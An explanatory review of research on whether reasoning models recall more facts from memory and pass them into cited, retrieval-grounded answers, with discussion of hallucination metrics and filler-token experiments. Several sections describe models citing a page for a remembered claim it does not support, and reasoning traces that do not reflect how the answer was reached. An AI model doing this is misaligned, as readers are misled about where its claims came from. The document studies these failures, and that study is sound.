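# Chain-of-thought reasoning and claims from memory in answers grounded on retrieved documents

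## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long run of intermediate text before it gives its answer. Users could already get step-by-step working from large language models by asking for it in the prompt, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Reasoning models do this without being asked because their developers trained them to, usually with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each attempt, often by checking only the final answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as typical examples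 of reasoning models. It adds that developers build these models on top of ordinary chat models and leave the internal structure mostly unchanged, so the difference lies in the training.

The intermediate text is the reasoning trace, which users of a reasoning model often cannot read. OpenAI does not show it to programmers who use its models, and Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, according to its developer documentation page *Thinking*. Some models, called hybrids, let a user switch reasoning on or off. Researchers like hybrids because the switch does not change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and hold whatever the model has learned. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used three hybrids so that any difference between the two modes could not come from a difference in stored knowledge.

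Parametric knowledge, or memory, is what a model can state from its weights without being given a document. Answering from memory alone is called closed-book. In open-book answering, the model also receives documents, and a retrieval-grounded answer is an open-book answer that is meant to be based on them. A search program fetches pages for the question, the system adds them to the model's input, and the model writes a reply from them, often with a citation after each sentence. This lets the model answer questions about things missing from its training data, and lets readers check the answer against the pages.

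Chain-of-thought reasoning and retrieval are now often used together, with a reasoning model reading the retrieved pages. The question is whether facts from the model's memory enter the reasoning trace and then appear in the cited answer as if they came from one of those pages. A parametric claim is a statement, in the trace or the answer, that comes from the model's memory and not from a supplied document.

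### Truth and support

Researchers call a model's made-up statements hallucinations, but the word has two meanings. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of human-checked summaries, distinguishes text that conflicts with facts about the world from text that departs from the passage the model was given. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes the same distinction, using "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the source. Some earlier researchers had treated the source as the standard of fact, which gives the two words the same meaning.

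Whether a retrieved document supports a claim is separate from whether the claim is true. Suppose a search returns a page that correctly gives Australia's currency as the Australian dollar but wrongly gives its capital as Sydney. A claim in the model's answer could be supported by the page or not, and true or false, which gives four kinds of claim.

| | The page supports the claim | The page does not support the claim |
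|---|---|---|
| **True** | Australia's currency is the Australian dollar. | Australia became a federation in 1901. |
| **False** | Australia's capital is Sydney. | Australia became a federation in 1921. |

Claims in the right-hand column are unsupported, and those in the bottom row are factual errors. "Australia's capital is Sydney" is a factual error that a model would repeat if it followed the retrieved documents perfectly. The 1901 claim is a benign addition, which is an unsupported claim that is true or acceptable by common knowledge.

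An unsupported claim may also contradict the page, as "Australia's capital is Canberra" does, even though it is true. Bao and colleagues use a similar case, in which a passage states that water has a smell and a summary states that it is odorless. A knowledge conflict occurs when a document contradicts what the model would answer from memory.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the distinction into two scoring rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it counts only if the reference text contradicts a claim or if a specific, checkable claim is false. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference text is therefore a hallucination under the first rule but not the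 second. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with the verdicts of AI judges. For most pairings of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the judge was told to use the factual-correctness rule instead of the faithfulness rule.

Their factual rule treats a contradiction of R as an error. This makes sense when R is a quiz's answer key, but a retrieved web page can be wrong. Scored against the page about Australia, the correct answer "the capital is Canberra" would count as a factual error. Answers based on retrieved documents therefore need separate checks for truth and support.

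The rule for counting hallucinations can move a model several places in a ranking. Bao and colleagues had experts mark summaries from ten models on passages where automatic detectors disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth best when they counted only "unwanted" hallucinations, meaning those that contradict the passage or are neither supported nor true. When they also counted questionable and benign ones, it fell to joint seventh. Any hallucination rate over documents therefore depends on how the evaluators treated true additions.

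A true sentence can still mislead if its citation points to a source that doesn't support it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call a citation marker "a promise about provenance", meaning that a reader who follows it will find where the sentence came from. A reader who follows the marker for the 1901 claim finds a page with no such date. The reader cannot tell whether the model misread something, invented the date or remembered it correctly, because the 1921 claim would look exactly the same. To find out, the reader has to redo the research that the citation was meant to save. Most readers will not click the marker at all, and to them the remembered fact will seem to come from the cited source.

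A citation can be correct even when the model didn't get the claim from the cited document. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital. If the model produced the answer from memory and then looked for a matching page, the citation is correct, but the page had no effect on the answer. They call this post-rationalization. Readers can't detect it from the answer, because an answer drawn from the page would have the same words and the same citation marker. Supported claims can therefore come from memory too, though readers can see signs of this only when a claim is unsupported.

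### The four links

The hypothesis is that reasoning makes this problem worse, and it has four parts:

1. Reasoning makes a model recall more from memory.
2. It does so even when the model has documents at hand.
3. Recalled claims pass from the trace into the answer.
4. The answer presents them as retrieved.

An invented example illustrates all four. A user asks who designed the Hollin Ness lighthouse and when it went into service. The search returns one page, which names Ada Merrin as the designer and gives the tower's height but no date. The model's trace reads: "The page gives Merrin as the designer but no date. I recall that the light went into service in 1887. So Merrin, 1887." The answer reads: "Ada Merrin designed the Hollin Ness lighthouse, which went into service in 1887 (source: page 1)."

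Link 1 holds if the same model, with reasoning off, would not have produced 1887. Link 2 holds because the date came up while the page was in context. Link 3 holds because the date then moved from the trace to the answer, and link 4 holds because the citation marker at the end of the sentence covers both halves of it. The date is a benign addition if the light did go into service in 1887, and a factual error if the year was 1878. In both cases, the marker wrongly attributes the date to the page.

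This could have gone differently at any step. The model might have recalled nothing, whether or not it wrote a reasoning trace. It might have kept to the page and not tried to supply a date. It might have ended its trace with "I recall 1887, but the page does not confirm it, so leave it out", or given the date in its answer and said that it came from general knowledge.

Gekhman and colleagues and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) both give direct evidence for the first link, finding that reasoning helps models reach facts already stored in their weights. Those are closed-book results, so they do not necessarily carry over to the second link. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites earlier work on six models in which placing an unrelated passage before a question made the model disregard its trained answer in over 60% of cases. If documents suppress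 recall that strongly, a trace written with documents in the context might contain few facts from memory to pass on.

The later links can shrink the effect too. Suppose each trace adds at most one remembered fact, and write r for the share of questions where that happens, a for the share of those facts that reach the answer, and s for the share of those that end up under a citation. The share of questions whose answer carries a recalled fact from the trace under a citation is then

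r × a × s.

With made-up values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.1, or one question in ten. If a is close to zero, a trace full of remembered facts does little harm to the citations. Even a high product would not show that the trace was responsible, since the same fact might have reached the answer without it.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

A trace can be faithful in two senses, which *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) distinguishes. *GRACE* is a collection of reasoning traces. People judged every step in the test set, and AI judges did so in the larger training set. The paper defines a step as context-faithful if the documents support everything the step introduces, or if the step follows validly from them. Process faithfulness is about whether the trace reflects how the model actually arrived at its answer. Context-faithfulness also applies to answers, whereas process faithfulness applies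 only to the trace.

The lighthouse example shows that a trace can be faithful in one sense but not the other. "I recall that the light went into service in 1887" is not context-faithful, because the page has no date, but it may be process-faithful if the date in the answer did come from that recall. If the page did contain the date and the trace consisted only of "the page gives 1887", every step would be context-faithful. But if the model would have written 1887 whatever the page contained, the trace would be a poor account of how the model reached its answer.

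A person with the documents can judge context-faithfulness by reading, but reading is not enough to judge process faithfulness. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) describe two routes from prompt to answer, one through the trace and a shortcut around it. A trace may look sensible, and may even contain all the information needed to predict the answer, while the model takes the shortcut. They point out that finding out whether the model needed the trace requires altering it and seeing what happens to the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes the same test. If changing a step that ought to matter hardly ever changes the answer, the trace is weak evidence about how the model produced it.

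Links 1 and 2 need no assumption about process faithfulness, because they concern only what appears in the trace. Link 3 does need one, because a date that appears in both the trace and the answer may have been generated separately each time from the same weights.

### Two rival explanations

One rival explanation is that the trace makes no difference. On this account, the model would have added the same fact while drafting without a trace, because language models fill gaps in documents from memory anyway, and the addition just appears earlier when there is a trace. This is plausible. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on multiple-choice questions without documents, planting a misleading cue in the trace in some runs and training a wrong answer into the model's memory in others. Either change alone could alter the final answer. Memory evidently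 has some influence on answers that does not depend on the trace, though the experiment did not test whether this holds when the model also has retrieved pages.

The other rival explanation is training. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers may teach a model to write fuller, more confident replies, since a remembered fact, such as a date, can help earn the reward when it is correct. The model would then add more outside facts than its predecessor did, whatever a particular trace contained. Reasoning models as a group could therefore do worse on cited answers even if the trace did not cause the problem. Some reasoning models do add outside facts to summaries, but comparing different models cannot by itself distinguish this explanation from the hypothesis.

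The three accounts predict different results in three experiments, all with documents supplied.

| Experiment | The trace brings the facts in | The model adds them anyway | Training changed drafting habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch reasoning on and off in one model | More remembered facts in the answer with reasoning on | No difference | No difference |
| Delete the remembered fact from the trace and have the model write the answer again | The fact usually disappears from the answer | The fact stays | The fact stays |
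| Give the reasoning model an empty trace and compare it with the chat model its developers started from | No difference | No difference | The reasoning model still adds more |

The deletion experiment tests link 3 most directly. Any edit disturbs a trace, so the experiment needs a control that deletes an unrelated sentence of similar length. Even then, the result can understate the trace's role, because other remembered details left in the trace may prompt the model to recall the date again.

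Switching reasoning on and off is the easier comparison, but its results can be misleading. Gekhman and colleagues describe what they call ON/OFF bias, in which training may have made a model better at answering in one mode, for instance because it saw more examples of that mode. A difference between modes could then come from training and not from anything in the trace. To separate the effect of the mode from that of the text, they kept reasoning on but replaced the trace with the phrase "Let me think." A study of cited answers could use the same control. Khan and Bhuyan provide a design for the comparison with the original chat model. They took three search agents that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested them against that model. Every system received the same five passages per question, so differences in what the systems found could not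 be mistaken for differences in how they cited.

More than one account may be partly right. If turning on reasoning doubled the number of remembered facts in cited answers, and deleting remembered facts from the trace removed half of that increase, the trace would cause part of the increase and something else would cause the rest.

The newest commercial models are hard to test in any of these ways. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to run without reasoning, and users cannot turn off thinking on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neither company gives outsiders the raw trace, so outsiders have to run the sentence-deletion experiment on models whose traces they can read and rewrite, mostly those with downloadable weights.

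## How reasoning helps a model recall facts from memory

Researchers can test whether reasoning improves recall by asking one model the same factual questions with reasoning on and off, supplying no documents, and counting the right answers. The test doesn't require reading a reasoning trace. Several teams ran this test in 2026, and reasoning raised the number of right answers in most of the models they tried.

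It is harder to explain why reasoning improves factual recall than why it improves mathematics. A model multiplying two long numbers needs to record intermediate results, and it can do so in its reasoning trace. The question "Who wrote this book?" has no intermediate results. One would expect the model's weights either to contain the author's name or not, and a longer trace cannot add it to them.

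### Answers that turn up only with reasoning on

Gekhman and colleagues ran the most detailed version of the experiment. They tested three hybrid models, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro and the open-weight Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 questions from each of two sets. SimpleQA-Verified is a corrected selection from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. EntityQuestions fills in templates, and the team used four of them, which ask what company makes a product, what label represents a musician, who wrote a book and whom a person married.

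A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. The team therefore sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and scored them with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of the 100 answers to a question are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(100 − c, k) / C(100, k).

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of 100, and C(100 − c, k) is the number of ways to pick k that are all wrong. A question with 5 correct answers has a pass@1 of 0.05. Its pass@20 is 1 − C(95, 20) / C(100, 20), or about 0.68, so a random draw of 20 answers would include a correct one about two times in three. A question with no correct answers scores zero at every k. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

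Testing at large k helps distinguish two ways reasoning could help. If reasoning only makes the model give answers more often that it already gives occasionally, the two modes would differ at k = 1 but converge as k grows, because enough tries without reasoning would find the same answers. If reasoning brings out answers that the model practically never gives without it, the gap would remain at k = 100. Gekhman and colleagues found the second pattern. All three models scored higher with reasoning on both datasets, the gap often widened with k, and Qwen3-32B's score on SimpleQA-Verified nearly doubled at some values of k.

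Ω summarizes each pair of curves as one number, the average relative gain in pass@k, with the gain at each k weighted by k. If the experiment measured only pass@1 and pass@2, and reasoning raised them by 20% and 50%, Ω would be (1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5) / 3 = 0.4. Ω was largest for the weakest of the three models.

Ω is more informative about what a model has stored than about what a user sees, because a user normally gets one answer. The gain from reasoning is smaller for a single answer. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 20.6% of SimpleQA-Verified and 45.7% of EntityQuestions. With reasoning, it was right on 27.9% and 56.9%, although Gekhman and colleagues calculated those two figures on slightly fewer questions (975 and 961).

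Breaking a question into easier ones can hardly explain why reasoning helps on the 903 of 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions that are labelled as needing only one step. Reasoning did not help noticeably more on the questions labelled as complex, but there were few of those and the uncertainty was wide, so a difference is still possible.

### More computation before the answer

One explanation is that reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers, regardless of the content of the trace. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs its whole network once for each. A model that writes 500 tokens before answering does 500 more rounds of computation than one that answers at once, and it might use some of that computation to find the fact.

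To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's trace with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The single phrase they used to control for ON/OFF bias helped less, so the gain did not come only from being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, scores rose until the filler reached 2,048 tokens and fell at 4,096 and beyond.

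One of their example questions is what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although in its trace it only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the short one.

Filler raised single-answer accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2%, while real reasoning raised it to about 28%. On EntityQuestions, filler reached 55.4% and real reasoning about 57%. On these questions, most of the single-answer gain from reasoning seems not to depend on its content. Filler never matched real traces on Ω, which gives most weight to large k, so the content presumably matters most for answers that take many samples to appear.

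A 2023 study replaced reasoning with dots in the commercial models of the time and found no benefit. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a benefit in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer, which raised accuracy from 54% to about 72%. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

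It is less clear that filler helped those models remember. On sums of two remembered facts, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. When Brauer and colleagues decoded the model's internal states on the questions it still got wrong, they found both facts but not their sum, so the model had retrieved the facts and failed to add them. Gekhman and colleagues' questions require no addition, so their results are better evidence about recall, but the filler experiments in that study used only Gemini-2.5-Flash.

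If extra computation alone lets a model recall a fact, the fact need never appear in the reasoning trace. Turning reasoning on would then put more remembered facts into the answer, but the trace would contain no sentences stating those facts for an experimenter to delete. None of the three accounts in the previous section predicts this combination. However, filler is an artificial trace, and nobody has measured how often real traces work this way.

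### Related facts as a route to the answer

The other explanation depends on the content of the reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues read the traces and found few chains of deduction. The model mostly listed candidate answers, described searches it would make, and recalled facts on the same topic. They suspected that the recalled facts make the right answer easier to reach. They call this factual priming, after the psychological finding that thinking of one concept makes related ones come to mind more easily.

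To test this, the team separated the facts from everything else in the trace. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, extracted every self-contained factual statement. The team then had models remove statements that only repeated the question or that gave away either the correct answer or the one Gemini-2.5-Flash had been about to give. They kept statements that mentioned the answer in passing. They gave the remaining list back to Gemini-2.5-Flash both as extra context with reasoning off and in place of the trace with reasoning on. For each version, they ran a control with meaningless text of about the same length.

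The facts beat the meaningless text in both versions. On EntityQuestions, replacing the full trace with the list of facts worked just as well and used far less text. With reasoning off, the list still recovered most of the pass@k gain, so the model could use the facts without reasoning over them again. A list that names the right person in another context is a strong hint, so a stricter version removed every statement containing the answer. It helped less but still beat the meaningless text.

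The paper's example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?"

1. With reasoning off, Gemini-2.5-Flash answered Jitari Malla, which is wrong.
2. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev, which is right.
3. The team extracted the list and removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king.
4. With reasoning off and the shortened list as context, the model again answered Birendra.
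5. With reasoning off and meaningless text of the same length, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

Step 5 shows that length alone was not enough here. But this example is unusually favourable, because listing nine kings in order turns a question about position into the much easier question of who came next. Most questions in the two datasets, such as whom somebody married, have no such sequence leading to the answer.

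Factual priming also produces many facts that the question doesn't ask for. The Nepal question needs one name, but the trace contained ten kings. If the model were writing a paragraph from a retrieved page, it could also use the other nine from the trace.

### When the recalled facts are wrong

A model may recall supporting facts incorrectly. To study the effect of such errors, Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each extracted fact by searching the web. They dropped traces with no facts and traces containing facts that the checker could neither confirm nor refute. They called a trace clean if every fact in it was correct and hallucinated if at least one was false.

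| | Correct final answers after clean traces | Correct final answers after traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this difference comes from the questions. A question about an obscure person tends to produce both false supporting facts and a wrong answer, whether or not one causes the other. The team therefore compared clean and hallucinated traces within each question, using questions that had at least ten traces of each kind and leaving out those that the model always or never got right. They plotted one point per question and fitted a line, whose slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes close to the origin, a model that answers a question correctly in 50% of its clean traces does so in about 42% of its hallucinated traces on SimpleQA-Verified and 43% on EntityQuestions.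 Applying the ratios from the table instead would give 32% and 23%. Comparing within questions therefore removes more than half of the apparent effect on SimpleQA-Verified and about three quarters on EntityQuestions.

The remaining association still doesn't prove that a false fact causes a wrong answer. On any given attempt, the model may start from the wrong person, which would make both the supporting facts and the answer wrong. To settle this, an experiment would have to replace a false fact in the trace with the true one and have the model answer again.

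The checker was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so it must have marked some true but poorly documented facts as false. The team checked twenty verdicts by hand and found them all correct. That is reassuring, but a checker with a 10% error rate would pass such a test about 12% of the time.

The audit suggests a way to improve accuracy. The team calculated that choosing, for each question, only among traces whose recalled facts were all correct would raise it from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This requires a search engine to check every recalled fact, which removes much of the benefit of answering from memory.

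Reasoning can also stop a model from recalling facts it knows. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) argues this by comparing answers with and without reasoning on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. When a model is unsure, thinking for longer gives it no new evidence and may lead it to abandon a correct answer it would have given straight away. The next section covers how often reasoning models make such errors without documents.

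### Missing facts and facts the model cannot reach

If reasoning helps a model find facts it has already stored, it should improve answers about those facts much more than answers about others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests this prediction. The test is difficult because it has to establish what a model has stored without using the same questions that reasoning is supposed to help with.

To test whether a model has encoded a fact, the paper recreates the conditions under which the model probably learned it. The team took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, for each, cut the article off just before the words that state it. For example, an article about the Scottish band Love and Money breaks off just before the bassist's name. With reasoning off, the model tried eight times to continue the text and eight times to answer a question about the missing name, given the same text. The fact counts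 as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task are right.

To meet the stricter requirement of knowing a fact, the model must get more than half of its answers right on each of four questions asked without the passage. Two ask for the bassist given the band, and two ask for the band given the bassist. The team ran these questions with and without reasoning on 13 models, collecting about 4.5 million answers. Some were ordinary chat models, which the team asked to think step by step.

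Together the two tests sort each fact into one of five groups. The figures below are percentages of the facts, for six of the models.

| Model | Not encoded, not known | Encoded, not known even with reasoning | Encoded, known without reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Not encoded, known only with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
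| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.4 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 had encoded about 95% of the facts but could not recall a third of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 21.5 of those 33.7 percentage points, or 64%. Across models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall without it. For facts that were not encoded, the paper gives the recovery rate as 5–15% in one place and 5–20% in another. The 20% limit fits the paper's figures better, since GPT-5-mini recovered 3.2 of 17.2 percentage points, about 19%.

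The gap between those two rates is the best evidence that reasoning helps a model recall stored facts. It isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it could have used to work out the answer. The team prefers recall as the explanation because its questions need only one step, and that seems right for most of them.

Greater variety in answers cannot be the main reason that reasoning helps recall. A model that only guesses more widely will more often be right at least once in eight attempts, but it won't more often be right seven times in eight, whereas most of the models trained to reason became more consistent with reasoning on. The Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to think step by step, were more often right at least once but less often consistently right. Chain-of-thought prompting may therefore be a poor substitute for trained reasoning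 in experiments on recall, though the two groups of models differ in many other ways.

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini-3-Pro, it added 20.1 points on encoded facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 11.3 points on those from the most-visited fifth. People are more likely to need a search for obscure facts, so reasoning improves recall most on the kind of question where retrieval is most useful.

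The encoding figures also help explain how the gain from reasoning varies with model size. Among Gekhman and colleagues' three models, the weakest, Qwen3-32B, gained the most. Gemma3-1B, the weakest model in the table above, is less than a thirtieth of that size and gained almost nothing. It had encoded only about 14% of the facts, so there were few for reasoning to help it recall. The gain is probably greatest for models that have stored many facts but often fail to retrieve them.

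Reasoning leaves recall incomplete even in the largest models. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about facts on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model got full marks only for giving both accounts. Reasoning improved recall, but even with reasoning on, the best model, Kimi-K3, gave both accounts on only 52.4% of questions.

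### Training as another way to the same facts

Factors other than reasoning also improve recall. As discussed in the previous section, reinforcement learning may change what a model adds to its answers regardless of what its trace contains. Two experiments are relevant to this possibility.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, first compared GPT-OSS-20B's recall with and without reasoning. The model answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly when forced to write an empty trace, 60.1% with its usual trace, and 61.2% when also told to think step by step. Its developers trained it to reason before answering, so some of the 15-point gain may be ON/OFF bias. The small further gain from the instruction is more surprising. The same instruction did not improve the model's mathematics, which suggests that its usual reasoning was well suited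 to mathematics but slightly less well suited to recall.

Ma and Hewitt then trained the model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries they had not trained it on. The traces grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and they did not see better reasoning in them. Often the trained model just wrote the correct answer earlier in the trace.

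In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions immediately, without a reasoning trace. They removed from the test sets any question about a fact that also occurred in training. Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the average relative gain across models and datasets was about 27%. The training did not help on SimpleQA, where the models had almost never been right before. Prompting the models to think step by step without this training helped less, and less consistently.

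They also measured pass@k, up to k = 256, and found that the gap between the trained and untrained models narrowed as k grew. The untrained models could usually recall the same facts given enough attempts, so the training mostly made answers that were already possible more likely. Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, found that turning reasoning on produced answers that did not appear in 100 attempts without it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and question sets.

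A reasoning model may therefore recall more than the chat model it came from, even with an empty trace, if its developers rewarded it for factual answers. Yang and colleagues show that this can happen, but outsiders generally do not know whether it happened in a particular commercial model. This is another reason to give the results for the three hybrids more weight than comparisons between model families.

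### From closed-book to open-book

All of these experiments are closed-book, so the model can answer only from memory, and the scoring rewards it for using memory well. A model with a retrieved page has another source, and usually an instruction to keep to it. The closed-book questions also ask for the fact that the experimenters score, while the troublesome facts in a cited answer are more often details that the user did not ask for, like the date of the lighthouse.

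Two of the experiments nevertheless gave the model text to work from. Lists of related facts in the prompt helped Gemini-2.5-Flash with reasoning off. The encoding test gave each model a passage with one fact missing, and GPT-5 with reasoning off could supply that fact for about 95% of the passages. A retrieved page that covers the right topic but omits a fact is much like such a passage. Documents may therefore help a model recall facts without reasoning, which would support the view that models fill gaps from memory with or without a reasoning trace. However, both prompts invited the model to use its memory, and the one with the fact lists told it to fall back on internal knowledge if the context didn't help. The earlier finding that an unrelated passage often suppresses a trained answer points the other way, so the effect of documents may depend largely on how closely they match the question.

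Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *From Storage to Access*. They converted documents into short subject-relation-object statements and gave the model at most ten per question. They deleted every statement that contained the correct answer, so the model had relevant but insufficient material and, in practice, had to get a correct answer from memory. For Qwen3-8B, they compare the percentage of correct answers in the two modes on seven question sets.

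| Question set | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.9 | 60.1 |
| Natural Questions | 30.8 | 33.8 |
| PopQA | 19.6 | 22.3 |
| Bamboogle | 14.4 | 40.8 |
| MuSiQue | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.2 | 33.5 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.2 | 26.5 |

Reasoning helped on each of the top three sets, which consist of single-step questions. Results were mixed on the other four, which need several steps, with a very large gain on Bamboogle and small losses on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. On balance, reasoning still improved Qwen3-8B's recall when the context contained partial documents.

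The team made the same comparison on an older chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by prompting it to think step by step. Reasoning raised its accuracy on Bamboogle from 12.0% to 21.6% and changed the other six scores by at most two points. This fits the earlier sign that prompting a model to reason is a poor substitute for training it to.

Ying and colleagues later trained models to write down the missing facts, rewarding them whenever a separate, unchanged model could then answer the question. For Qwen3-8B, an AI judge decided that 80.3% of the facts it wrote could not have come from the supplied statements. This shows that a model can learn to add remembered facts to retrieved material when training rewards it for doing so.

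The test covers only two small models, one of them trained to reason, and it used bare statements instead of pages. The scoring is a larger problem. Ying and colleagues had removed the answers from the documents, so a model could get almost no questions right without going beyond them. A grounded system should hold back when its documents lack the answer, and these accuracy figures cannot measure whether reasoning models do so.

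## Factual errors of reasoning models answering without documents

The claim that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In the system card, a report on safety tests published with the models, OpenAI (2025) compared them with o1, its earlier reasoning model, on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and PersonQA. PersonQA contains questions about people that can be answered from public information. The table gives the results as percentages.

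| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47 | 49 | 20 |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44 | 51 | 79 |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1 but was also right more often. OpenAI said this was because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, but it did not know why the models differed in this way and called for more research. It had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

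The figures fit OpenAI's explanation. The PersonQA percentages do not add up to 100, and the rest are most likely questions that the model declined to answer (abstentions). On that reading, o1 abstained on 37% of the questions and o3 on only 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. Of the answers each model gave, 25% were wrong for o1 and 36% for o3, which is what one would expect if o1 mostly skipped the questions it was likely to get wrong. On SimpleQA, o1 abstained on only about 9% of questions, and the two models' error rates were much closer.

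Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, could find no further details of PersonQA and doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines. More importantly, o1 is also a reasoning model, so the finding that its successor guessed more is not evidence that reasoning causes hallucination.

### How errors and correct answers rise together

Results can depend heavily on how evaluators count errors. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions with reasoning off and again with reasoning on, and a larger model then answers the same questions.

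| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Abstained | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 40% | 47% | 32% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 29% | 58% | 86% |
| Correct minus wrong | 10 | 5 | 35 |

Researchers have called each of the three percentages a hallucination rate. Turning reasoning on raises all three, even though the model gets ten more questions right. Someone who acts on the answers can rely most on the larger model, since only 32% of its answers are wrong. But it does by far the worst on the last percentage, because it hardly ever abstains when it doesn't know the answer.

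That last percentage is the most relevant to cited answers. When a retrieved page omits a fact, the model faces a similar choice between supplying something and leaving the gap.

### Where newer models stand

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, uses this percentage in its benchmark AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no documents or tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained answers, the two main measures are

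net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

Only three of the 36 models in the November 2025 paper had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%, respectively.

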